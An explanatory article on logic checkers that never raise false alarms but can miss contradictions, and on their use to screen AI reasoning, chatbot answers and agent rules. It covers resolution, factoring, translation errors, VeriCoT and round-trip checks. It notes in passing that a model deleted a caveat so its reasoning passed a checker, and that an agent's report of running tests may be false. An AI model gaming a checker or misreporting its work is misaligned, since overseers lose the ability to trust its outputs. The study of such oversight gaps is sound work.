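# Logic checkers that never raise a false alarm but can miss contradictions, as checks on AI reasoning and rules

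## What a contradiction checker without false alarms does

A contradiction checker is a program that takes a set of statements and searches for a proof that they cannot all be true. The statements may be the steps of an argument, the terms of a contract or the rules an AI system has to follow. A person or a language model must first write them in formal logic, which is called formalisation. In *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025), for example, a language model translates a piece of AI reasoning into logical expressions, and a program called Z3 tests them. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides, where it can, whether formulas about truth values, numbers and other data types can be true together.

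Many checkers report only contradictions that exist in the formal statements, but they can miss some. Whether this is good enough depends largely on what people do when the checker raises no alarm. That question becomes pressing when a developer wants to use such a checker to screen an AI model's output or the rules the model follows.

### Models, literals and clauses

Let p stand for "the agent sends the file" and q for "a person has approved the sending". Now take three claims:

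- The agent sends the file: p.
- If the agent sends the file, a person has approved it: not-p or q.
- No person has approved it: not-q.

The "if" claim fails only when p is true and q is false, which is why "not-p or q" expresses it exactly.

No possible situation makes all three claims true. If p is false, the claim p fails. If p is true and q is false, the "if" claim fails. If both are true, not-q fails. Logicians call such a set contradictory, or unsatisfiable. A *model* of a set (unrelated to AI models) is a situation that makes every statement in it true. A contradictory set therefore has no model. Any two of the three claims do have a model. For instance, p and the "if" claim are both true when the agent sends the file with approval.

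A *literal* is a basic statement or its negation, such as p or not-q. A *clause* is a list of literals joined by "or", and it is true when at least one of them is true. A single literal counts as a clause, and so does the list with no literals, called the *empty clause*. The empty clause has no literal to make it true, so it is false in every situation, and any set of clauses that contains it is contradictory.

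Real rules usually apply to all files or all agents, so a clause can contain variables. For example, "not Sends(x) or Approved(x)" holds for every file x. Logic with such variables is called first-order logic. A standard procedure turns any finite set of first-order sentences into clauses that are contradictory exactly when the original sentences are.

### Resolution

The rule that many provers apply to clauses is *resolution*. It takes two clauses, one of which contains a literal and the other its negation, cancels that pair, and joins whatever is left with "or". On the three claims about the agent it needs two steps:

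1. From p and "not-p or q", cancel p against not-p. What remains is q.
2. From q and not-q, cancel q against not-q. What remains is the empty clause.

To see why this proves a contradiction, suppose some situation makes both of the combined clauses true. It cannot make both a literal and its negation true, so at least one of the clauses must contain a true literal besides the two that were removed, and that literal remains in the new clause. Every model of the old clauses is therefore also a model of the new one, and this holds over any number of steps. If the steps produce the empty clause, which has no model, then the original set had no model either.

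If the clauses contain variables, the program must find a substitution that makes the two literals match before it can cancel them. For example, to combine "not Sends(x) or Approved(x)" with "Sends(report)", it substitutes "report" for x and cancels the two literals, which leaves "Approved(report)".

The rule in this general form dates from January 1965, when Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* set out a logic for computers to use. Older systems kept each step of a proof simple enough for a person to grasp at once. Robinson saw no reason to hold a machine to that limit. For him, it was enough that a rule yielded only logical consequences and that a program could check that each application was correct. Resolution was faster than earlier theorem provers, such as that of Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, which substituted particular terms for the variables,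 batch after batch, and tested each batch for a contradiction. Resolution finds the useful substitutions as it goes. In one of Robinson's examples, a single resolution step refutes a pair of clauses for which the batch method would have had to generate far too many terms to find the contradiction.

Robinson calls a derivation of the empty clause a *refutation*. A refutation often uses only some of the starting clauses. In an algebra problem he works through, four of the six are enough. A subset that is contradictory by itself is called an *unsatisfiable core*, and it is useful because it narrows down where someone has to look for the mistake.

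### Soundness and refutation-completeness

A checker is *sound* if it never derives a contradiction from a consistent set. It is *refutation-complete* if it finds a contradiction in every contradictory set, given unlimited time and memory. Each property concerns a different cell of this table:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **The set is contradictory** | Contradiction found | **Miss: an incomplete checker leaves this cell open** |
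| **The set is consistent** | False alarm: soundness rules this out | Correct silence |

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that never raises an alarm is sound, but it misses every contradiction. So we can't tell from a checker's soundness how many contradictions it catches.

Robinson proved that resolution has both properties, in a version of the rule that also merges matching literals within a clause (a step called factoring). A set of clauses is contradictory if and only if resolution can derive the empty clause from it. For clauses without variables, the search always ends, because finitely many literals can form only finitely many clauses. For example, from p and "not-p or q", without the claim not-q, resolution derives q and then can derive nothing new. Since the rule is refutation-complete, the failure to derive the empty clause proves that the set has a model, namely the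 one in which p and q are both true.

When clauses contain variables, the search may never stop. Robinson gives an example from arithmetic with two clauses: zero is a number, and if x is a number, so is the successor of x. The clauses are consistent, but plain resolution keeps deriving that one is a number, that two is a number, and so on forever. He gives an extra principle that handles this case, though no correct procedure can stop on every input. In practice, someone sets a time limit, and if the program has found neither a contradiction nor a model by then, the correct verdict is *undecided*. A checker can therefore miss a contradiction because it lacks a rule that the proof needs or because it runs out of time.

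A refutation-complete method may also be unable to derive some consequences directly. For example, "p or q" follows from p, but resolution can't derive it from the single clause p because there is nothing to cancel. Resolution can instead show that "p or q" follows by adding its negation and looking for a contradiction. The negation consists of the two clauses not-p and not-q, and resolving p with not-p immediately gives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. A contradiction checker can use the same method to test whether a step in an argument follows from the steps before it.

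A checker is incomplete if it raises no alarm on some sets of statements that contain a contradiction. People sometimes excuse this by appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but those theorems concern a different kind of incompleteness. Gödel's first theorem is about theories, that is, sets of axioms. If a consistent theory contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then there is some sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Adding either that sentence or its negation to the axioms gives a consistent set, so a checker should raise no alarm in either case. Similarly, a theory whose only axiom is p neither proves nor refutes q, and this is not due to a flaw in the inference rules.

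### Three uses of the word "sound"

So far, "sound" has had its meaning in logic, which is that there are no false proofs. People who build program analysers, which look for errors in code, usually use the word to mean something close to the opposite. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* defines an analysis as sound if it reports all errors and complete if it reports only errors. By these definitions, a contradiction checker that never raises a false alarm but misses some contradictions is complete and unsound.

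Program analysts use "sound" in different senses. The coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University call an analysis tool sound if it gives no false alarms, which matches logicians' usage. Smaragdakis (2016) found that a sound dynamic analysis, which watches a program run, typically warns only of true bugs, while a sound static analysis, which examines the code without running it, catches all true bugs.

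The usages share an underlying definition. Smaragdakis says in his slides that an analysis is sound if its claims are true, but the claim often exists only in the user's mind. Meyer answered similarly when a reader objected that he had soundness and completeness the wrong way round. He said his analyser's claim is that a program it passes is free of errors. One of his examples is a tool that looks for dead code, which can never run, and wrongly marks some live code as dead. If the tool only advises programmers on style, the mistake is a false alarm, which Meyer counts as a failure of completeness. The same mistake is a failure of soundness if an optimising compiler deletes whatever the tool marks, because the compiler then removes code that the program needs.

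The same shift happens when someone installs a contradiction checker as a gate. As long as people act on its alarms, the guarantee against false alarms covers what they act on. A *fail-open gate* passes whatever raises no alarm, so there people act on the silence, and logical soundness guarantees nothing about silence. A supplier could truthfully describe the checker as sound while the gate lets contradictions through every day. (A *fail-closed gate* passes only what someone or something has proved acceptable, which is a different claim and needs a different proof.)

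The third use is a commercial guardrail from Amazon Web Services that tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions. In their main benchmark, the guardrail wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a soundness of 99.4%. The denominator includes every answer the guardrail declined to approve, so a guardrail that approved nothing would score 100%. An, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. About one in eighteen of the 179 answers the guardrail approved were wrong.

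This figure is a rate because language models do the translating in that product. Nobody can prove how well they will do it, so the makers have to measure the whole pipeline on examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in constraint reasoning, makes the related point that soundness becomes probabilistic when a trained neural judge replaces the symbolic verifier. Unlike a proof about inference rules, which holds for every input in the formal language, a measured rate holds only for inputs that resemble the test set.

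### Why contradictions matter, and what consistency leaves open

If a set of statements is contradictory, at least one of them is false, so an alarm is useful even though it doesn't show which one. The consequences are worse for anything that reasons from the statements, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that a set of rules implies both p and not-p. From p it follows that "p or r", for any statement r. Since not-p rules out p, r follows. If r is "the agent may delete the backups", the rules imply r, and by the same argument they also imply not-r. A program that consults these rules by the refutation method would find that any action it is asked about is both permitted and forbidden. Paraconsistent logics block this argument by giving up one of its steps, but resolution belongs to classical logic.

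Such a contradiction may appear only when the rules are applied to a particular case. An and colleagues report an example from an airline's refund policy. One formalised rule denied a refund to any passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted a refund to passengers whom the airline had denied boarding. The two rules are consistent on their own, since there might be no passenger to whom both apply. Adding one person who was denied boarding on a flight that operated makes the set contradictory. The guardrail has a separate verdict for this, "Impossible", and tests for it before checking whether an answer follows from the policy. Without that test, both "you are eligible for a refund" and "you are not eligible for a refund" would count as proved.

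Consistency is much weaker evidence for a set of statements than a contradiction is against it. Consistent statements are all true in some possible situation, but that may not be the actual one. For example, an AI agent's report that it ran all the tests is consistent whether or not it ran them.

An answer can be consistent with a policy without following from it. An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees. A visitor over 65 has $35.40 to spend in the low season and asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot answers no. Without credits, the price after the senior discount, a processing fee and tax is $35.75, so the answer is consistent with the rules. But the rules also let visitors buy credits at a reduced price and pay part of the fee with them. This brings the total to just under $35.34, which the visitor can afford. A search for contradictions between the answer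 and the policy correctly finds none, but the answer still misleads the visitor. To catch the mistake, a program has to check whether the answer follows from the policy.

Both questions concern the formulas, which may not mean what the text means. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives a simple example. Reversing a "greater than" sign in a correct translation can leave the formula's satisfiability unchanged. The solver then correctly returns the same verdict for both versions, although only one of them matches the original problem.

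## Translating AI reasoning and rules into logic

A sound checker can still be wrong about a text if the text is mistranslated into logic. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) consider a valid proof about a mistranslated sentence worse than no proof, because it passes checks that would expose an unsupported guess.

### The steps of a translation

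Suppose an AI agent works under the rule "An agent may delete a file only if the file's owner has approved." The agent reasons, "Dana owns the report. She has signed off on deleting it, so I may delete it." Translating the rule and the reasoning into logic takes five steps.

1. **Fix a vocabulary.** Here it consists of the names "dana" and "report" and the basic statements Owns(x, y), Approved(x, y) and MayDelete(y).
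2. **Split the text into single claims.** The agent's second sentence contains two of them: Dana signed off, and the agent may delete the report.
3. **Separate premises from conclusions.** The word "so" marks "I may delete it" as a conclusion, which the checker should test instead of taking it for granted.
4. **Write the formulas.** The premises become Owns(dana, report) and Approved(dana, report), and the conclusion becomes MayDelete(report). The rule becomes "for every y, if MayDelete(y), then some x has Owns(x, y) and Approved(x, y)".
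5. **Add the background facts that the speaker left unsaid.** The agent seems to assume that the owner's approval is enough. The rule only makes approval necessary, so the conclusion doesn't follow unless someone adds that assumption.

The translator needs to use the same symbol for "signed off" and "approved". If it uses two, the checker will miss the contradiction between Dana having signed off on the deletion and a later claim that she never approved it. Similarly, if "drives over 60" and "drives over 70" are separate symbols, a solver treats them as unrelated, but if speed is a number, it can infer that a speed above 70 is also above 60. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, therefore keep numbers out of the names of their basic statements when they translate Texas statutes. They drafted a vocabulary by hand from a few pilot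 rules, had a language model extend it, and then removed entries that combined several ideas in one symbol. The vocabularies for such statutes run to nearly 200 symbols.

Splitting a text can also lose the connections between its parts. One section of a statute may define a term used in another, or suspend a duty that another imposes. Amrollahi and colleagues translate each rule by itself and leave such cross-references to future work.

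Some sentences have more than one correct formula. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book, or that each read some book, not necessarily the same one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites human audits that found several legitimate readings for up to 48% of the sentences in translation datasets. The translator can also make mistakes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists the common ones: a wrong connective ("and" for "if"), an added or lost negation, "some" in place of "every", the wrong individual, and swapped arguments, as when "Dana approved Lee" becomes "Lee approved Dana". In texts of several sentences, the translator may also invent a statement or leave one out.

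### How a translation causes false alarms and misses

A company tells its agent: "Do not delete files. You may delete temporary files." People read the second sentence as an exception to the first. A translator who works sentence by sentence may write:

- not File(x) or not MayDelete(x)
- not Temporary(x) or MayDelete(x)

These clauses are consistent, since there might be no temporary files. Adding a temporary file called "cache", with the facts File(cache) and Temporary(cache), makes them inconsistent. Resolution derives "not MayDelete(cache)" from the ban and MayDelete(cache) from the permission, and these two give the empty clause. The alarm is correct about the formulas, but the company has not contradicted itself. The ban should have been "not File(x) or Temporary(x) or not MayDelete(x)", and with that clause the set has a model.

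A translation can also hide a contradiction. "The patient is nine" and "the patient is an adult" become age(patient) = 9 and Adult(patient). A solver treats "Adult" as a symbol with no built-in meaning, so it finds a model in which a nine-year-old is an adult. It can detect the contradiction only after someone adds the rule that every adult is at least 18.

The same problem arises with duties. "The agent must notify the user" and "the agent must not notify the user" become Must(notify) and MustNot(notify). Neither literal is the negation of the other, so the checker can't derive a contradiction from them alone. It needs an axiom that no action is both required and forbidden: "not Must(a) or not MustNot(a)". Philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas might reject this axiom, but an auditor needs it to find conflicting duties in a rule set such as the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules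 for how its AI models should behave.

Dropping the "must" from two conflicting rules and writing them as "Notify" and "not Notify" lets the checker catch a contradiction it would otherwise miss, but it also creates false alarms. These formulas describe what the agent does rather than what it ought to do. If a log shows that the agent broke a rule, the checker will therefore report a contradiction between the log and the rule, even though a broken rule can still be in force.

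In general, a translation causes misses when its formulas are weaker than the text and false alarms when they are stronger. In classical logic, adding a statement to a contradictory set never makes it consistent, so leaving out a background fact can hide a contradiction but not create one. Inventing a fact can create a contradiction. It can also make an unsupported conclusion follow, which matters when the checker tests arguments as well as consistency.

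### How much speakers leave unsaid

Real contracts leave a lot unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples from a dataset of non-disclosure agreements, in which earlier annotators had marked whether a contract supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They used a strict logical test that counts a claim as neutral if it neither follows from the contract nor contradicts it. Under this test, 71 claims changed from supported to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral, while only 18 moved from neutral to one of the other labels.

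One contract, for instance, covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". A lawyer would probably accept that this includes what people say aloud. Under the strict test, that conclusion follows only with the added premise that speaking is a form of disclosure. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, mostly disagreeing over whether a claim followed or needed an extra assumption.

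Researchers have tried several ways to supply the missing facts:

- **Let the solver's failures guide the search.** Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, run a solver, ask a language model for common-sense facts that might help, and run the solver again. This improved results on reasoning puzzles from which they had removed some common-sense information.
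- **Ask for the steps in between.** In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), a language model receives a premise, a claim and a label that tells it whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it. It then writes the reasoning that connects them. This helps to reconstruct an argument whose result is already known. It is a poor way to check one, because the model knows the answer it has to reach.
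- **Ask about basic statements one at a time.** Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, skip the list of background facts. Their program asks a language model whether it can verify a basic statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. In a medication-safety database of 228 asserted and 712 inferred statements, it found 92 conflicts, such as the inference that opioids are not addictive. The program uses a paraconsistent logic, so one conflict doesn't make everything else provable.

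All three depend on a language model's knowledge, and the solver can't check whether a background fact is true. Wang and colleagues also asked their models to write down the assumptions a contract relies on. For a clause about returning materials, one translation added permissions and duties that outlast the contract, though the clause contains neither.

### VeriCoT, a pipeline for chains of reasoning

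Language models often write out their reasoning step by step, in a "chain of thought", before they answer. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that translates this chain into logic one step at a time and tests each step with the solver Z3.

For each step, a language model first tries to write a formula with the symbols that the earlier steps introduced. If these are not enough, a second prompt asks for new symbols, and the model tries again, up to three times. Z3 then compares the formula with everything established so far. The step receives one of these verdicts:

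- **Untranslatable:** the model can't express the step in the logic that VeriCoT supports.
- **Contradiction:** the established statements imply that the step is false. VeriCoT doesn't add the step to them, so later steps don't inherit the contradiction.
- **Entailed:** the step follows from the established statements, either directly or with additional premises. If the step neither follows nor contradicts them, a language model looks for supporting premises in the question, in the source document and in common sense. VeriCoT discards any premise that contradicts what it has established.
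- **Ungrounded:** the step still doesn't follow after this search.

VeriCoT passes a chain of reasoning only if every step follows logically. It returns the premises in ordinary language so a person can decide whether to accept them. Another language model can optionally judge whether each premise comes from the source or is acceptable common sense.

One example is a chain of reasoning about whether a boy called Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. It starts from two facts in the question, that he was born in 2005 and that he lives with his parent Bob. The next step, that he is at most 18 in 2023, doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the language model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The step after that is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the source document, which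 sets the limit at under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without further premises.

The claim "Charlie is at most 15" does not contradict the formulas that Feng and colleagues print, although they write that VeriCoT would report it as a contradiction. The formulas limit Charlie's age to at most 18, and a twelve-year-old satisfies both limits. To find a contradiction, the program would also need a lower limit, such as the rule that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which would make Charlie at least 17. Without such a rule, VeriCoT should label the step ungrounded. It would still reject the step, but a checker that only searches for contradictions would raise no alarm.

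Feng and colleagues tested the program on three datasets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. ProofWriter contains artificial puzzles with small sets of facts and rules. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about American tax law.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among all chains | Chains that passed after feedback |
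|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 60.1% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 33.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 25.2% |

An answer was more likely to be right if its chain passed, though on BioASQ the difference was only about three percentage points. Most correct answers came from chains that did not pass. On SARA, 80% of answers were right, but only 13.2% were both right and verified. When Feng and colleagues switched off the search for premises, between 0.6% and 3.3% of chains passed, so almost all the chains that VeriCoT verifies depend on premises supplied by a language model. Feng and colleagues had these premises rated too, and 83.9% of the common-sense ones on SARA counted as acceptable, but the rater was also a language model.

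The last column shows the results after the model saw the verdicts and revised its reasoning. Many more chains passed, but the overall share of correct answers changed by less than two points on each dataset. Among the chains that passed, the share of correct answers fell on ProofWriter and SARA.

The scores also measure only whether the final answer was right, and a correct answer can come with a bad translation. In a ProofWriter example that Feng and colleagues print, the chain concludes that the mouse visits the rabbit, and this step passes, but the formula Z3 tested was "if the mouse is big and every big thing visits the rabbit, then the mouse visits the rabbit". That formula is true in every situation, so the step would have passed even if the mouse were small.

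### What a search for contradictions alone would miss

Chains in VeriCoT failed most often because of an ungrounded step. Such a step is consistent with what came before but doesn't follow from it, so a checker that looks only for contradictions misses it. The same is true of the chatbot's answer about the park fees, the agent's conclusion that it may delete Dana's report, and classic fallacies. For example, given "if the tests fail, the agent stops" and "the agent stopped", the tests may have failed, but that doesn't follow from the two statements.

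A false claim can also go undetected because the statement it contradicts is not yet among the formulas. Earlier in the example about the mouse, the chain claims that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. This is false because the source text says that the rabbit eats the dog. Yet the step was labeled ungrounded rather than contradictory, probably because Z3 compares each step with what the earlier steps have established, and none of them had stated what the rabbit eats.

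A contradiction verdict can also depend on an added premise. In a BioASQ example, a reasoning chain includes the claim that certain channels in cell membranes let large drug molecules through. The source text gives these channels a limit of 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. VeriCoT reports a contradiction only because it adds the common-sense premise that all such drug molecules are heavier than that, so anyone who acts on the alarm has to accept this premise.

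Testing whether each step follows is therefore much stricter than looking for contradictions. It is usually the better test for a chain of reasoning, where every step is supposed to have support. The rules in a set are not supposed to follow from one another, so an auditor has to look for contradictions instead.

### Translation errors measured in 2026

How often translations go wrong depends heavily on the text and the language model. Clark and Katz tested three small open models, the largest with about seven billion parameters, on translating English sentences into logic. On three established reasoning benchmarks, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference. On a new set of long sentences, each with seven to ten basic statements, only 23% did.

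The newest models do far better on textbook mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on translating textbook statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. An older language model, acting as judge, rejected 11.0% and 12.8% of their translations, respectively. A review found that most of these rejections were mistaken and confirmed errors in 0.5% and 1.4% of the translations that Lean accepted as well-formed. These are lower limits, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

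Contracts are harder. In the study by Wang and colleagues, language models translated contract clauses and claims into logic, and Z3 gave the verdict. The verdict was right in 74.5% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 42.1% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the pipeline almost never reported a contradiction where there was none, but in 7.1% of all examples it labeled a real contradiction neutral. Contradictions made up only about a tenth of the dataset before Wang and colleagues enlarged it, so the pipeline may have missed a large part of them. These errors arose in the translation, because the formulas Z3 received didn't contain the contradictions.

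Wang and colleagues also asked the models to give the verdict themselves, as if they had run the solver. With Claude, accuracy rose to 83.0%. But all the models sometimes reported that a claim followed or was contradicted when running the code gave "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases with GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% with Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen when the invalid inputs are excluded. A buyer should therefore check that a product runs a solver and doesn't just have a language model predict the result.

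A formula that runs without errors may still be wrong. *Law And Order* (2026) points out that a well-formed program for tax law can encode a different rule from the one in the statute. The same problem has come up in mathematics, where Meta claimed in spring 2026 to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) quotes a critic from the Lean community who looked at one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of the book's target statements as formalised, but he could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had checked the proofs, but it can't check whether a formal statement matches the one in the textbook.

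Two common shortcuts for finding such errors don't work well. The first is to check whether the solver gives the expected verdict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* proves that if a right and a wrong translation lead to the same verdict, no score based on the verdict alone can tell them apart better than chance. The second is to measure how closely a formula's text resembles that of a reference formula. Suo and Emami (2026) point out in *Quizzing the Translation* that changing "every" to "some" alters very little text but can ruin every inference that follows. They instead use a theorem prover to test what a translation implies and what it doesn't. On deliberately damaged translations, the severity of the error explained 80% of the variation in their score, against at most 17% for earlier measures. But their method needs a correct reference formula, which someone translating a new text doesn't have.

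### Round-trip checking

Amrollahi and colleagues propose a check that needs no reference formula. A language model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. Z3 tests whether any situation makes one formula true and the other false. If none does, the two formulas are equivalent, and the rule passes.

This method was tested on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 produced equivalent formulas for 67 traffic rules and 48 wildlife rules, and GPT-5.2 for 92 and 51. When the formulas differed, a language model tried to find the earliest faulty translation, repaired it and redid every step after it, up to three times. This raised Claude's results to 128 and 66, and GPT's to 124 and 60. In most cases, GPT identified the first translation in the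 sequence as the faulty one, whatever the real cause. When Claude found the faults and GPT did the rest, the formulas were equivalent for 136 traffic rules and 72 wildlife rules.

Equivalence is weak evidence that a translation is right. Amrollahi and colleagues had a separate, smaller language model compare each original rule with the English version made from its formula. Across all their repair methods, it judged the two unrelated or contradictory for 16.2% of the rules that passed and 28.1% of those that failed. The smaller model also makes mistakes on legal text, so these percentages are not error rates, but they do suggest that many wrong translations pass.

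The reason is that only the first of the loop's three translations uses the original text. Suppose that the rule is "agents may not delete files unless a person approves" and that the first translation drops the "unless" condition. Translating the formula back into English gives "agents may not delete files", and translating that into logic gives the same formula again. Z3 correctly finds the two formulas equivalent. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses a condition that is absent from both formulas. For an error to escape in this way, the model only has to make it once and then translate accurately. A lost exception is also the kind of error that causes false alarms later.

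Clark and Katz tested a similar loop with small models. They took correct formulas, damaged each in one place, and had the models translate them into English and back. The loop rejected only 22% of the damaged formulas on ProofWriter and 16% on PrOntoQA, another set of artificial puzzles. On their long sentences, it rejected nearly all the damaged formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones. Better models would probably accept more of the correct formulas, but they might not catch more of the damaged ones, since a good translator translates a damaged formula faithfully into English and back.

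In the Texas study, every repair method failed on 26 rules. Some needed a concept that the vocabulary lacked, and others had nested conditions or a numerical limit that depended on something else. In rules with exceptions, the English version often turned the exception into a positive statement, and the second formula then reversed the meaning. So a failed round trip is a useful sign that a person should look at the rule.

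A check can catch more if it compares a formula with another translation of the source sentence. The Amazon guardrail translates the same text several times and compares the results. Clark and Katz's checker uses a hand-written grammar of English, not a language model, to derive the possible readings of a sentence. It accepts a formula only if Z3 proves it equivalent to one of those readings. The checker rejected every damaged formula in their tests. When a reasoning program answered only the questions for which every formula had passed, all its answers were right, but it answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter. The sentences were simple and uniform, and the checker needed special settings for each benchmark. It also accepted some readings that people rarely intend, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P".

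### Whether to formalise at all

Some critics think that translating reasoning into logic loses too much. VeriCoT could not translate the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications" in a tax case, because its logic has no way to express a possibility. After receiving this verdict, the model deleted the remark, and its chain of reasoning passed the check. The conclusion didn't depend on the remark, so deleting it did no harm in this case. But a checker that rewards reasoning without caveats could train a model to leave them out.

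Ordinary rules also rely on defaults, which hold unless something unusual comes up. Wang and colleagues give the example that people understand a contract not to require anything illegal, even if it contains no such clause. In classical logic, someone has to write that exception down. Wang and colleagues also note that first-order logic blurs the differences between what someone must do, may do and does, and that legal scholars worry about losing room for interpretation. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a logically sound claim can still mislead people, because they infer more from it than it implies.

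One alternative to translation is to reason about the sentences directly. Kekatos and colleagues describe systems based on natural logic, which change a sentence word by word and track whether each change preserves its truth. The proof consists of ordinary phrases, so there is no separate formula that could be wrong.

A richer logic can answer some of these objections. Deontic logics have separate symbols for duties and permissions, and answer set programming, a form of logic programming, can handle defaults. A better argument for formalising is that people can inspect the formal version. When VeriCoT passes a chain of reasoning, it lists the premises that someone must accept. Wang and colleagues suggest also having a solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite verdict, so that a lawyer has to decide only about those. Formalising also loses little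 when the claims are mostly arithmetic. Kekatos and colleagues report that VeriFin, which uses an SMT solver to check financial claims against company filings, accepted none of 600 false claims.

Formalising is easier to justify for rules than for AI outputs, because a developer can translate a rule set once, have experts correct it, and use it many times. An AI model's outputs need a new translation every time, and usually no person reads it. Translating and correcting rules still takes a lot of work. Amrollahi and colleagues consider checking statutes by hand impractical on a large scale, but they also warn that safety-critical systems should not use even translations that pass their check unless a qualified expert has reviewed them.

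## What each omitted inference rule makes the checker miss

Even if the translation is perfect, a checker can miss a contradiction if it lacks an inference rule that the proof needs. Developers often leave rules out because most rules add clauses that the program has to store and compare. An omission that does no harm on one kind of input may hide a very simple contradiction in another.

### Why dropping a rule keeps the checker sound

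Removing an inference rule from a sound checker leaves it sound, because any proof it can still find is also a proof in the original checker. If the original can't derive the empty clause from a consistent set of clauses, the reduced checker can't either. But it misses a contradiction if every proof of that contradiction uses the removed rule. The same is true if a developer keeps a rule but restricts which clauses it may combine.

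The argument applies to programs that act only on what they have derived. If a program also draws conclusions from what it fails to derive, a missing rule can cause a false alarm. Logic programming, for example, often uses "negation as failure", which counts a statement as false if the program can't prove it. These four statements are consistent: user 17 is banned, Lee is user 17, everyone who is not banned has an account, and Lee has no account. But a program that uses negation as failure and can't reason about equality fails to prove that Lee is banned, so it treats him as not banned. It then infers that he has an account and reports a contradiction.

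A missing rule also affects checkers that test whether each step of an argument follows from the earlier ones, as VeriCoT does. The prover will fail to prove some valid steps, and a gate that rejects unproved steps will reject them.

### Factoring

A company has two rules for its agent's log. The first is "Of any two requests, which may be the same one, at least one is logged." The second is "Of any two requests, which may be the same one, at least one is not logged." If P(x) means that request x is logged, the clauses are:

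- P(x) or P(y)
- not-P(u) or not-P(v)

If someone picks the same request twice, the first rule implies that it is logged and the second that it is not. First-order logic assumes that at least one thing exists, so the set is contradictory. The words "which may be the same one" are necessary because, if the two requests had to be different, two requests with only one of them logged would satisfy both rules.

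Resolution without factoring can't find the contradiction between "P(x) or P(y)" and "not-P(u) or not-P(v)". It removes one literal from each of two clauses and joins the rest, so two clauses of two literals always produce another clause of two literals, never the empty clause. Here, cancelling P(x) against not-P(u) leaves "P(y) or not-P(v)". Resolving this with either original clause gives a copy of that clause with different variable names. A program that discards such copies soon runs out of new clauses and stops without raising an alarm.

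*Factoring* finds a substitution that makes two literals of the same clause identical and then merges them. With this rule, the proof takes three steps:

1. In "P(x) or P(y)", substitute x for y and merge the two literals. What remains is P(x).
2. In "not-P(u) or not-P(v)", substitute u for v and merge. What remains is not-P(u).
3. Cancel P(x) against not-P(u). What remains is the empty clause.

Robinson's resolution rule includes factoring, since it can cancel several literals of a clause at once. Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning, argued for treating resolution and factoring as separate rules, according to *Set of Support, Demodulation, Paramodulation* (Bonacina, 2022), a history of the field. Since then, "resolution" has often meant the rule that cancels a single pair of literals, so a developer who implements only that rule gets an incomplete checker.

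Storing each clause as a set, so that a repeated literal counts only once, does not replace factoring. Temple University's course notes *CIS587* give the example of "P or P" and "not-P or not-P". A program that merges the repeated literals reaches the empty clause, while one that keeps both copies never does. But P(x) and P(y) are different literals that become identical only after a substitution, so both programs miss the contradiction about the log.

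A program can also undo the effect of factoring. Many provers use *subsumption*, which deletes a clause as redundant if some substitution turns another clause into all or part of it. Substituting z for both x and y turns "P(x) or P(y)" into "P(z) or P(z)", which is just P(z) if clauses are sets. So a program without a safeguard derives P(z) by factoring and then deletes it because the longer clause subsumes it. According to Bonacina, a program can prevent this by letting a clause delete only clauses that are at least as long, or by counting repeated literals separately.

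The puzzle of the barber who shaves exactly those who do not shave themselves depends on similar details. If b is the barber and S(x, y) means that x shaves y, the clauses are:

- S(b, x) or S(x, x)
- not-S(b, x) or not-S(x, x)

When x is the barber himself, the first clause implies that he shaves himself and the second that he does not. In TUM's *Exercise Sheet 8*, from a logic course, students use resolution to prove from two rules about what every barber does that there are no barbers. The rules are consistent on their own, but adding the claim that a barber exists makes them inconsistent.

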